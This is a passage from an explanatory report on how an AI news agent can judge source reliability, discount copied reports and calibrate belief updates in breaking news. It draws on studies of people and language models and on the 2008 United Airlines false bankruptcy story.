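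Von Sydow and colleagues followed the agents over time in networks of 50, where agents could share their beliefs. When the evidence was right 66% of the time, the agents that revised their trust did better at first. Agents with fixed trust later overtook them because some groups of trust-revising agents had settled on the false answer and treated contrary evidence as support for it. A test that covers only an agent's first few updates could therefore favor revising trust, even though this method can later keep the agent from correcting a false belief.

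The 2024 simulations by Hahn and colleagues separated the effect of trust revision from that of communication. They counted a population as polarised if at least one agent's degree of belief was above 0.999 and at least one other's was below 0.001. Agents with fixed trust that did not communicate never polarised. Belief-based updating of trust and communication each produced polarisation on their own. Together they could produce more than the sum of their separate effects, and polarisation increased with the size of the network. The agents aimed only at accuracy, so partisanship or motivated reasoning cannot be the cause.

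These results come from simple simulated worlds with a single claim, whereas a news agent has other evidence. They still give a strong reason not to count agreement with the agent's own beliefs in a source's permanent record. When a site reports something improbable, the agent can lower its trust in the site for that story, then reverse or confirm the change once the facts are known.

### Interpretive blindness

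The process goes furthest when the agent reads only one body of testimony. Asher and Hunter (2021), in *Interpretive Blindness*, describe a learner that starts with a probability of 0.6 that a news feed is trustworthy and 0.4 that it isn't. Each new instalment has a probability of 0.8 if the feed is trustworthy and 0.2 if it isn't, so it multiplies the odds of trustworthiness by four. The learner's probability that the feed is trustworthy rises to 0.86 after one instalment, 0.96 after two and 0.99 after three, although the learner has not checked anything and the later instalments may only repeat the earlier ones.

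The learner also assumes that the feed is complete, so it treats whatever the feed leaves out as probably false. As its trust in the feed approaches 1, the probability it assigns to any rival account approaches 0. Evidence that appears only in a rival account then has no effect, even if it is correct. Asher and Hunter call this condition *interpretive blindness* and prove that Bayesian updating leads to it under these assumptions.

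A possible remedy is a hierarchical model, which adds a second level of beliefs about what makes a source trustworthy, such as whether it is consistent, whether its predictions come true and whether other sources agree with it. The learner could then notice that its favourite feed fails these tests, but Asher and Hunter show that the remedy fails against testimony they call argumentatively complete, meaning that it contains an answer to every objection. Such a feed publishes attacks on the rival report, then on the rival's reputation, then on the standards for judging reputations. If the learner accepts each attack, adding a third or fourth level does not help.

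Their solution is a rule called Discount, which stops the learner from letting a body of testimony reduce the credibility of its rivals to zero. In their example, the two accounts then keep probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the learner can keep learning from both. The learner has to adopt the rule before it stops listening to the other side.

The proof assumes that the learner can find out about events only through testimony. That assumption fits some conspiracy theories better than most breaking news, where the facts usually come out in a form that is hard to dispute. The greatest risk for an agent with retrieval is that, within a single conversation, it might read ten pages from one site and count each as a further reason to trust that site. An agent that stores notes about sources could carry the error into later conversations. To avoid both problems, an agent should count a report toward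 its source's record only after the report has been checked.

### How language models treat sources

A language model has no explicit *r* or *a* unless a developer supplies one. It has learned from its training data how people write about ministries, newspapers and anonymous accounts, and experimenters can measure how this affects its answers.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, building or event. The researchers asked each model for the detail, first with no sources named and then with each table attributed to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media account. The shift in the model's answer measured the effect of the source alone. The models favoured government over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users, although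 repeating a less favoured source's claim could reverse the order. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

This order is sensible as a first guess, but the sources were fictional and had no track record, so the experiment shows only how much weight the models give each type of source by default. Reliability also depends on the subject. For example, a government agency is a good authority on its own register of buildings but sometimes a poor one on how many people its police have injured. The models are also several generations old and had to answer without reasoning first.

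Telling a good outlet from a bad one of the same type is harder. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) cites a large test by Ashkinaze and colleagues in which models distinguished reliable from unreliable sources about as well as chance, and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability. In the first hour of a story, a small local outlet may have the only reporter on the scene, and a model that favors popular sources would give that outlet too little weight.

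Jhang's own experiment varied only whether information came with a source. A model judged a claim, such as that it had rained because the ground was wet, and then learned something that strengthened or weakened it. The new information began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Jhang tested 15 configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In 13 of them, hearsay moved the probability significantly less than stated information did, by 2 to 9 percentage points. Nobody knows the correct discount for these everyday claims, so the experiment can't establish whether the models discount hearsay enough.

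"Someone said" also made the models more likely to move in the wrong direction, both in the three main configurations and in the four that Jhang ran through a command-line tool. This is clearly a fault. In the Bovens and Hartmann model, a speaker's untrustworthiness can reduce the weight of a report to nothing, but it never makes the report evidence for the opposite. To treat a report that way, the tested models would need some reason to think that the speaker tends to be wrong, and an anonymous "someone" doesn't provide one.

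Discarding a report is a different error from discounting it. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, used a game with two urns, one with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue. The model saw one chip from the chosen urn, and a second participant reported the colour of another. The report was true 80% of the time, but the model had to estimate that figure. If, for instance, 80% of the chips in the red urn are red and 80% of those in the blue urn are blue, seeing a red chip multiplies the odds of the red urn by 4. A report of a red chip with 80% reliability multiplies them by about 2.1. If the model estimates the reliability at 50%, the report multiplies the odds by 1 and so has no effect.

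Models from OpenAI and Anthropic set the reliability of a participant's report to one half, in effect discarding it, in 13% of sessions when the prompt did not describe the participant. That rate was 77% when the prompt described a Black elementary-school boy and 17% when it described a white one. The models often wrote that they were ignoring race and age to be impartial. Warning them that reports are sometimes inaccurate roughly doubled the rate at which they discarded reports. This matters for breaking news because the first accounts of a fire or a shooting often come from bystanders, whom journalists describe by age, sex and background.

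Telling models whether each report had been true corrected most of the bias. Arnold and colleagues had five model configurations play twelve rounds, gave them this feedback after each one, and scored their trust. By the last rounds, the gap between a model's trust in Black and white participants with identical records was below 0.02 in four of the five configurations. A developer who wants a model to weigh sources fairly should therefore give it the sources' records, since general advice to be careful made the bias worse.

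Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor substitute for testing it. Schuster and colleagues also asked their models which of two sources was more credible, and in 38 of 195 comparisons the model named the opposite source from the one it had favored in its earlier behavior. A model that responds correctly to evidence for a claim may not respond correctly to evidence against it. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) varied how informative and reliable the evidence was, and found that models handled confirming evidence as Bayesian theory requires but failed with disconfirming and irrelevant evidence.

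### Reliability in the retrieval system

Developers can also estimate reliability outside the model. Ordinary retrieval ranks pages by how closely they match the query, so a fabricated story about the dam can rank above an accurate one. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that finds matching passages, then multiplies each one's match score by a term for the reliability of its source. A passage from an unreliable source therefore has to match the query much better than one from a reliable source to reach the model.

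*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) presents RA-RAG, a system that retrieves from each source separately, estimates how reliable each one is, and combines their answers by weighted majority vote. If the sources are independent and choose between two answers, the correct weight under Bayes' rule is the logarithm of the source's likelihood ratio. A source that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of its answer by 9, and one that is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. It therefore takes six of the weaker sources to outvote the stronger one, compared with two in a simple majority vote.

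Weighting the answers is the better design for breaking news. Reranking can push the only early report so far down the list that the model never reads it, and the agent then acts as if there were no report. With a likelihood ratio, the agent can read a doubtful report, adjust its belief slightly and search for confirmation. Reranking makes more sense for an older story with many reports, where the model cannot read everything and good sources are easy to find.

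Either system depends on the accuracy of its estimates. A single score per source also hides differences between subjects. A financial newswire, for example, may be much more reliable on interest rates than on earthquakes.

### Why calm-time records may not hold in the first hour

Most reports in any outlet's record are about ordinary events, so an agent has to decide how far that record applies to an extraordinary one. Palonen makes the case for trusting it. Suppose an agent has a great many reports of an ordinary event and one report of a rare event. If reporters often made mistakes, some of the earlier reports would have described the rare event by accident. None did, so errors must be about as rare as the event itself. The probability that the unusual report is true therefore approaches 0.5 as the number of ordinary reports grows, however rare the event seems, and it is still about 0.2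 even with three earlier false alarms.

The argument depends on Palonen's explicit assumption that a reporter is as likely to be wrong about an ordinary event as about a rare one. Palonen suspects that assuming the opposite is merely biased, but there are good reasons to assume it for breaking news. A reporter writing a routine story about a court ruling or a company's results has a document to work from and time to read it. A story in its first hour may rely on a frightened witness, an unnamed official or a video of uncertain origin, and the newsroom is competing to publish first.

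A source's record can also mislead when the source has not changed. Take the local site from the dam example, with *r* at 0.8 and *a* at 0.1, and suppose it usually reports claims that have an even chance of being true. About 98% of its positive reports will be correct. But when it reports an event with a prior of 0.02, the report has only a 46% chance of being correct. An agent that stored "98% accurate" and applied it to the dam would be far too confident. It should instead store the two rates behind the likelihood ratio.

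If the site is also less careful under pressure, its report is even weaker evidence. Lowering *r* from 0.8 to 0.5 for the first hour reduces the likelihood ratio from 41 to 11 and the agent's belief that the dam has failed from 0.46 to 0.18.

The agent's operator has to estimate the size of that reduction from data on early reports, and ordinary archives are a poor source of these. Outlets often correct a story at the same web address, so an archived page may contain the evening version of a report the agent would have read that morning. To measure how accurate an outlet's early reports are, the operator has to save each page with its retrieval time and score the first version separately.

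Such records will be small for a long time, and until they grow, the agent can also use the general record at reduced weight. Suppose an outlet was right in 98 of 100 routine reports and in 6 of 10 first-hour reports. Counting every report equally gives an accuracy of 0.95, which almost entirely reflects the routine reports. If the agent counts each routine report as a tenth of a first-hour one, the estimate is (9.8 + 6)/20, or 0.79, and each new first-hour report it scores will change the estimate noticeably.

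## Discounting reports that repeat one another

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only when reports are independent, and in the first hour of a story they often aren't. A news agency such as Reuters sends out one article, and dozens of client papers print it. A newspaper group runs the same text in all its papers. Other outlets repeat a rival's report of a resignation, and the rival may then cite their coverage as confirmation. An agent that searches during that hour can find ten articles that all rest on one reporter's phone call.

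*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of a random sample of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. The real share is higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the archive and many articles' copies fell outside it. Of 150 matched pairs the researchers classified, 52 were agency stories, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were other licensed material and 8 reproduced a press release. Nearly all the rest were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages.

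### The United Airlines story of 2008

An old story can also return as new. In December 2002 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the parent company of United Airlines had filed for bankruptcy. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) reconstructs what happened when the article resurfaced six years later. On Sunday, September 7, 2008, it apparently appeared among the most viewed business stories on the website of the *Sun-Sentinel*, a Florida newspaper, with no date to show it was from 2002. Google News indexed it. On Monday an employee of a financial information firm found it while searching for recent bankruptcies and sent a summary to Bloomberg's service for traders.

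| Time on September 8 | Event | United share price |
|---|---|---|
| Before opening | Previous close | $12.30 |
| 10:53 a.m. | The summary goes to Bloomberg's service | $11.85 |
| 11:00 | The price reaches its low | $3.00 |
| 11:03 | A Bloomberg News headline cites the article | rising |
| 11:07 | Nasdaq halts trading | about $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg reports United's denial | halted |
| 11:29 | Bloomberg posts a correction | halted |
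| 12:30 p.m. | Trading resumes | about $11.25 |
| Close | | $10.92 |

At its low, United's stock had lost 76% of its value. Shares in four other large American airlines fell by 26 to 32% at their worst. United's price took until the seventh day to reach the level that Carvalho and colleagues predicted from the stock market, other airlines and the oil price. They tested several explanations for the slow recovery and found no support for any.

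By 11:03 a reader could have seen the story on the *Sun-Sentinel* site, on Google News, in the firm's summary and in a Bloomberg headline. All four came from one 2002 article. That article would have been in the archive whether or not United filed for bankruptcy again in 2008, so it was almost no evidence of a new filing, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

The text gave United's share price as 97 cents, a clue that the story was old. The date was less helpful, as NPR's Schaper reported that the research firm insisted the story on Google was dated September 8, 2008, while a Tribune spokesman replied that the contents were clearly from 2002. Lehmann, who spoke for the firm, said in an account carried by Catholic Online that he knew something was wrong when the phone started ringing as soon as the story came up. He then checked Bloomberg and found that "we were the only ones reporting this".

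### The arithmetic of copying

Suppose an outlet has a 0.8 chance of reporting an event if the event happened and a 0.2 chance if it did not. One report then has a likelihood ratio of 4, and two independent reports have a combined ratio of 4 × 4 = 16.

Now suppose there is a chance *c* that the second outlet simply copies the first. Once the first has reported, the second will report with probability

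*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.8 if the event is real, and *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.2 if it is not.

With *c* at 0.9, these are 0.98 and 0.92. The second report multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.92, or about 1.07, so the two reports together multiply them by about 4.3. The last column below starts from a prior of 0.10, as in the finance minister example. From that prior, one report of this kind would give a probability of 0.31.

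| Chance of copying | Factor from the second report | Both reports together | Belief in the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 16.0 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 2.93 | 11.7 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 6.0 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 4.3 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 0.31 |

Ten independent reports would multiply the odds by more than a million. If nine of the ten each have a 0.9 chance of being copies of the first, together the ten would multiply the odds by about 7, which is less than two independent reports would.

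The calculation assumes that outlets copy without checking. If an outlet calls the ministry first and, as a result, reprints 90% of true stories but only 60% of false ones, its decision to reprint a story has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of the story being true. A reprint from a careful newsroom can therefore be evidence for a story even when it contains no new facts.

Waiting for a second source removes far more false reports when that source works independently of the first. Suppose the prior probability of a resignation is 0.10 on each of 1,000 mornings, and the first outlet reports 80 real resignations and 180 false ones. If the second outlet works independently, waiting for it to confirm each report leaves 64 real and 36 false, which removes 80% of the false reports. If the second outlet has a 0.9 chance of copying the first, about 78 real and 166 false reports remain, and only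 8% of the false ones are removed.

Metales and colleagues tested such rules on a simulated stream of claims in which each lie came with ten verbatim copies. Accepting a claim after three reports let in every lie and only a quarter of the truths. Requiring reports from two apparently separate origins let in 57% of the lies and half the truths. The second rule missed the other half of the truths because the simulation gave them a single origin, but an agent using it would likewise not accept a true story that only one outlet has.

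### Correlation neglect in people

Economists call the failure to allow for shared sources *correlation neglect*. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, studied it by paying people to estimate the number of items in imaginary containers. Four computers each produced an independent estimate. One group of 47 subjects saw all four. Another 47 saw the first computer's estimate and three averages, each combining that estimate with one of the others. These subjects could recover a hidden estimate by doubling the average and subtracting the first computer's estimate. Simply averaging the four numbers on the screen gave the first computer's estimate a weight of 5/8 instead of 1/4. In one task the true number was 10,000 and the four estimates averaged 7,232, but averaging the numbers on the screen gave 4,888, because the first computer's estimate was very low.

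Enke and Zimmermann scored each subject from 0, for fully correcting for the overlap, to 1, for not correcting at all. The median was 0.68 in the group with overlapping information and 0.05 in the group without it. With payments tripled, the median with overlapping information was still 0.65, and subjects did not improve over the ten tasks. The best-fitting model put about 14% of subjects close to a full correction and 69% close to none, a split that the medians don't show.

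Most subjects could do the arithmetic, however, and usually erred because they didn't notice that anything needed correcting. The median error fell to 0 in a simpler version of the task, and drawing subjects' attention to the overlap also greatly reduced the error. News readers have a harder task than these subjects, because nobody tells them which reports overlap.

### Whether language models count copies

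Metales and colleagues gave four language models false claims about invented people, attributed to invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. Some prompts included a note saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. The table gives the percentage of false claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with the note | Three differently worded reports |
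|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 74 | 34 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 82 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 | 100 |

The models had no information about which claims were true, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the relevant result is the change between columns. The two small models treated reprints as confirmation and ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro barely responded to reprints but overreacted to the note. It had accepted 64% of the false claims after a single report, but with the note it rejected every claim, true or false. Allowing the models to answer "unsure" did not stop the double counting. With that option, phi4 answered "unsure" for 68% of the claims after one report but accepted 96% after three copies.

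These models are old, and newer ones vary widely. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models on scenarios with conflicting sources, varying whether the supporting reports rested on separate observations or on a single one. The change moved GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but GPT-6 Sol's and Qwen3.8-27B's by less than one. GPT-6 Sol relied on the sources' past records instead. A model that recognizes that two reports share an origin may still fail to discount them. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) documents this problem in medicine, where models give too much credit to separate publications from the same clinical trial.

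When a prompt includes the correlation between reports as a number, the best models account for it almost perfectly. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, asked models to judge a hidden yes-or-no fact from two sources that each issued three reports. Every report was right 65% of the time, and the prompt stated how strongly the errors in one source's reports were correlated. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact Bayesian probability in all but one or two of 2,976 cases. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, counted three fully dependent reports as 2.9 independent ones, when it should have counted them as one. News articles don't come with a stated correlation, so an agent built on even the strongest model has to estimate it first.

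### Removing near-duplicates

The simplest remedy is to delete copies before the model reads anything. Metales and colleagues break the first 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping five-word sequences. For each pair of articles, they divide the number of sequences the two share by the number of distinct sequences in both, and they treat the pair as copies if the result is at least 0.6. They then group articles connected by a chain of such matches and show the model only the earliest article in each group.

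Client papers often cut the agency credit, first line and last third of a story. The method found 92% of reprints with all these cuts, but none of 600 articles that language models had reworded. Even if it finds 92% of copies, an attacker who sends ten has a 57% chance that the method misses at least one, which then looks like a second source.

To catch reworded copies, the researchers also checked what share of the names, numbers and quotations in a later article was missing from the earlier one, and treated the later article as a copy if that share was below 40%. This caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 independent reports. But it caught 17% of articles that journalists had written from a shared source, because journalists usually add details of their own. The check also can't distinguish "the minister confirmed" from "the minister denied". On a developing story,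 a system that keeps the earliest article in each chain might therefore discard a later denial or correction as a copy.

The researchers inserted claims into real articles and tested both checks together on those articles. The share of reworded lies that phi4 accepted fell from 67% to 14%, or to 34% when the rewriter had invented extra details. The share of true claims accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 but by 10 for Llama 3.2, which had relied on repetition to accept true claims too. The checks still failed to catch sources that coordinated a lie without copying each other.

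Detecting recirculated stories requires a long archive. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a collection of 18.8 million news articles for testing forecasting agents. They remove articles that repeat another article's web address, its headline within seven days, or nearly all of its text. The seven-day headline check would not have connected the United story to its 2002 original, and comparing texts would have done so only if the collection went back that far.

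### Tracing a claim to its origin

Tracing sources can link articles that share no wording. The agent looks in each article for an agency credit, a link or a phrase such as "according to", opens the cited source, and repeats this until it reaches a page that cites no earlier report. It then records who published that page, when, and how the reporter claims to know. Metales and colleagues suggest further clues, including common ownership, publication times, and shared errors or quotations.

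An agent often can't trace a story to its source, because papers remove credits and the first publisher may be behind a paywall. The earliest page it finds may not be the original, since a search engine may have indexed an agency's story only on a client's website. When an article has no publication or modification date, Ye and colleagues use the time a program collected the page, which is reasonable for most news but would have misdated the United story to 2008. False credits can also fool an agent. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight models give to evidence, even when nothing authenticates the source.

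Sometimes nothing in the text of two reports shows that they share a source. For example, two reporters can call the same unnamed official and write articles with different words and quotations.

### Grouping by origin before combining

Once the agent has traced the reports, it can group those with the same origin, work out a single likelihood ratio for each group, and multiply the ratios together. This limits the influence of a much-copied story better than taking the median of separate forecasts from each document, which counts every copy separately.

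The simplest method counts each group of reports as one, which discards evidence if the reports are only partly dependent. Shao and colleagues calculate that if the errors in reports from one source have a correlation of 0.3, a second agreeing report is worth 0.53 of an independent one, and a third is worth 0.18. At a correlation of 0.6, these values fall to 0.24 and 0.03.

They also measured how telling models to use only each source's earliest report affected accuracy. When the reports shared a label but had independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction, and their expected Brier scores worsened by 0.044 from the best possible score of 0.133. Claude Haiku 5.5's score worsened by 0.030 in that case but improved by 0.030 when the reports were fully dependent. Taking the majority view within each source would worsen scores by less than half as much as keeping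 only the earliest report. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* cites a similar practice in medicine, where reviewers following the Cochrane Handbook link all reports of one study but retain the useful information in each. An agent should likewise keep a new witness account or document from a second article even if the rest of the article is copied.

Discarding real corroboration can cause a large error when the event is rare. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* (2026), describe a genetic trait that 1% of newborns have. Among babies who test positive on one test, 70% have the trait, compared with 20% on another test. If the tests are independent given whether a baby has the trait, a baby who is positive on both has it with probability 0.983. Most people's answers are far too low, often because they average the two figures or take the higher one. An agent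 that wrongly removed the second result as a duplicate would stay at 0.70.

In the minister example, both possible mistakes worsen the agent's expected Brier score by about 0.1. An agent that treats a probable copy as independent states 0.64 when it should state 0.32, and one that treats an independent report as a copy states 0.31 when it should state 0.64. An agent that can't tell whether a report is a copy should therefore use an intermediate chance of copying, such as 0.5, which gives a belief of 0.40. It should also search for a report based on a different witness or document. One such report raises the odds as much as 22 more articles that each have a 0.9 chance of being copies.

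## How far one report should move a belief: overreaction and underreaction in people

Once an agent has estimated a likelihood ratio for a report, Bayes' rule determines how far its belief should move. For about sixty years, psychologists and economists have measured how far people actually move their beliefs, and they have found both overreaction and underreaction. Researchers have since run similar tests on language models.

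### Conservatism and base-rate neglect

The standard experiment dates from the 1960s. It resembles the urn game that Arnold and colleagues gave to language models, but has only one participant. The subject sees one poker chip from a randomly chosen bag and states the probability that the bag is the mostly red one. Since the subject knows what the bags contain, Bayes' rule gives an exact answer to compare with the subject's.

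The psychologist Ward Edwards concluded from such experiments that people revise their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough, an error known as *conservatism*. Later studies mostly support this. Benjamin (2018) reviewed the research in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* and found that people overwhelmingly infer too little from signals (pieces of evidence). In an experiment by Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues (2025), subjects acted as if they had missed 28% of the signals. They also misread 19% of the signals that contradicted their prior beliefs.

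Benjamin found that people give too little weight to their priors as well, which is *base-rate neglect*. A formula that the economist David Grether used in 1980 separates the two errors:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^*α* × (likelihood ratio)^*γ*.

Bayes' rule sets both exponents to 1. A *γ* below 1 is conservatism, and an *α* below 1 is base-rate neglect. In the finance minister example, with a prior of 0.10 and a likelihood ratio of 6, lowering the exponents to 0.5 has these effects:

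| *α* | *γ* | Error | Belief after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.5 | Conservatism | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 1 | Base-rate neglect | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Both | 0.45 |

Someone who makes both errors ends up close to the right answer here only by luck. If the prior were 0.50, base-rate neglect would have no effect, and conservatism would raise the belief to only 0.71 when it should be 0.86.

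Base-rate neglect distorts beliefs more when reports keep arriving, because people discount everything they learned earlier each time they update. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, show that a person's beliefs can then follow the latest signals and still be too moderate on average. A belief can even weaken after supporting evidence. Suppose a reader who is 90% sure of a resignation sees another report with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The odds should rise from 9 to 13.5. With *α* at 0.5, the reader shrinks the odds from 9 to 3 before multiplying by 1.5, and ends up only 82% sure.

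### Weak and strong signals

Conservatism in laboratory experiments is hard to reconcile with financial markets, where prices often move more than the news seems to justify. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, argue that the strength of the evidence explains much of the difference. Earlier experiments seldom used weak evidence. In every study Benjamin surveyed that showed subjects one chip drawn from one of two mirror-image bags, the chip had at least a 60% chance of being its bag's majority colour, which is a likelihood ratio of at least 1.5.

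In their model, people know which way a piece of news points but have only a rough idea of its strength. Knowing this, they move their estimate of its strength towards a middling value. In the extreme case, a reader cannot tell strong reports from weak ones and treats every report as having a likelihood ratio of 4. That reader will overreact to an ambiguous post with a true ratio of 1.2 and underreact to a signed statement with a ratio of 50. A reader with a better sense of strength makes smaller errors in the same directions.

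The researchers define the strength *S* of a signal as the size of the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. If strengths and people's estimates of them both follow log-normal distributions, the strength that people perceive is on average

*kS*^*β*,

where *β* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how sensitive people are to differences in strength. The smaller *β* is, the more alike all signals seem to them.

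The model applies when people notice the news, understand its direction, estimate its strength sensibly and know that their estimate is imperfect. It does not cover people who ignore weak news altogether or mistake its direction.

In March 2021 the researchers tested the model in abstract experiments with 500 people online. A computer picked one of two decks with equal probability, one mostly spades and the other mostly diamonds, and showed the participant one card from it. Across rounds, the share of the majority suit ranged from 50.5% to 95.3%, so the likelihood ratio ranged from 1.02 to 20. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, which made exact mental arithmetic difficult.

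Participants treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two thirds as strong. They switched from overreaction to underreaction when the majority suit made up 64% of the deck, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. The researchers' best-fitting curve has *k* = 0.88 and *β* = 0.76, which implies roughly these responses:

| True likelihood ratio | Ratio people act on | Correct belief, from 0.50 | People's belief |
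|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 7.6 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The overreaction to weak signals looks small in percentage points because the correct revision is also small. When the two decks were identical, 96% of participants answered exactly 50%, so a reluctance to give that answer does not explain the overreaction. Errors were larger in early rounds and among people who gave more erratic answers or scored worse on a short reasoning test. This fits the explanation that people make these errors because they are unsure how strong a signal is.

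A second experiment in March 2024, with another 500 people, varied the prior between one quarter, one third and one half. The switch came at 68%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. Base-rate neglect was slight (*α* between 0.94 and 0.98), and allowing for it barely changed the result.

**Basketball fans.** Card-deck problems are more like a math test than like news, so in April 2024 Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning an imaginary professional game. Each sequence started with 2 minutes 40 seconds left in one of the four quarters. The fans were told the correct probability at that moment, then updated their estimate after each of four possessions, in which a team either scored or missed. The correct probabilities came from a calculator based on past games.

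A basket in the first quarter is weak evidence of the final result, while one in the fourth is strong evidence. The fans understood this but underestimated the difference. They gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the proper weight and fourth-quarter events less than two thirds of it, switching from overreaction to underreaction around the third quarter. Their *β* was 0.41, so they were less sensitive to the strength of evidence than the card players, perhaps because the situation was more complicated.

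### Testing beliefs without knowing the right answer

These experiments depend on knowing the correct probability. Nobody knows it for a live news story, but two tests can still show whether an agent's revisions are reasonable.

A rational agent's current probability equals the average of the probabilities it expects to hold later, which is called the *martingale property*. In the finance minister example, the agent starts at 0.10 and is about to check the newspaper. It has a 15% chance of finding a report and rising to 0.40, and an 85% chance of finding none and falling to 0.047. The average is 0.15 × 0.40 + 0.85 × 0.047 = 0.10, its starting probability. If the agent expected its probability to average 0.20 after checking, it should move to 0.20 at once.

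The agent's expected change in belief is therefore zero. It can still know that one direction is more likely, because frequent small falls can balance rare large rises. Here the belief falls by about five percentage points on 85% of mornings and rises by thirty on the rest. So a run of small downward revisions on one story is not evidence of a fault.

A researcher can test the property by collecting many revisions and checking whether anything the agent knew beforehand predicts their average. If an agent at 0.80 lowers its estimate on average, it was overconfident at 0.80. People fail such tests in other ways too. In the *Weighting Models* experiment, participants often became more certain of one possibility regardless of the data.

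*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) derives a second test from the same property. The test compares how much a belief moves with how much uncertainty falls. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in probability. *Uncertainty* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 0.50 and zero when the agent is certain. For a rational agent, movement and the fall in uncertainty are equal on average.

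The proof takes one step of algebra. If the belief goes from *p* to *q*, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*).

The martingale property means that *q* equals *p* on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. The result holds for any kind of evidence and any number of steps. *Excess movement* is average movement minus the average fall in uncertainty.

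Suppose an agent's belief in a coup goes from 0.2 to 0.8, then to 0.3, and finally to 0 when the story proves false. Its movement is

0.6² + 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.70.

Uncertainty falls from 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to 0, a reduction of 0.16. Movement is more than four times as large, but only an average over many stories can show that the agent swings too much. On this one path, the agent may have read a good report, then a credible denial, then proof that the report was wrong, and responded correctly each time. A rational agent starting at 0.2 averages 0.16 of movement, so it can produce movement of 0.70 or more in up to 0.16/0.70, or 23%, of cases.

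A single belief path can be strong evidence of irrationality if it moves an extreme amount. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that a rational agent starting at 0.50 has less than a 5% chance of accumulating movement above 5. A single path with little movement never counts against the agent, because there may have been little news.

Overreaction and base-rate neglect make beliefs move too much, while underreaction makes them move too little. When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, the movement in their beliefs was 20% higher than the fall in their uncertainty. Forecasters whose beliefs moved too much on one event tended to show the same pattern on others. A computer program's predictions of baseball games moved slightly too little.

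An agent can pass the test and still be a poor forecaster. Suppose 20% of coup rumours are true and the agent gives each one a probability of 0.20 until the outcome is public. Its average movement is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16, which equals the fall in uncertainty, even though the agent ignored all the news before the outcome. The test also misses errors in revisions that start from 0.50, where 2*p* − 1 is zero. The test should therefore supplement the Brier score.

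Random noise in the stated probability can make an agent fail. Suppose an agent checks a story every 15 minutes for a day, and its probability randomly moves up or down by three percentage points each time. Each change adds 0.0009 to movement, so 96 of them add 0.086, more than half the 0.16 that a whole story should produce from a starting belief of 0.20. An agent that checks often should keep its probability the same when it finds nothing new.

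### Betting and financial markets

Augenblick and colleagues used the movement test to look for their pattern in markets, where people bet real money and researchers can't calculate the correct probability. They inferred beliefs from prices. For example, if a bet that pays $1 when a team wins costs 25 cents, the implied probability of a win is about 0.25.

The sports data came from Betfair, an online betting exchange, and covered more than 5 million transactions on about 260,000 events in soccer, basketball, baseball, ice hockey and American football from 2006 to 2014. The financial data covered options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 1996 to 2018. The researchers used the prices of options with the same expiry date to calculate the probability that the index would be in each of ten ranges on that date. They did this for 955 expiry dates and tracked the probabilities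 over the last 100 trading days before each one.

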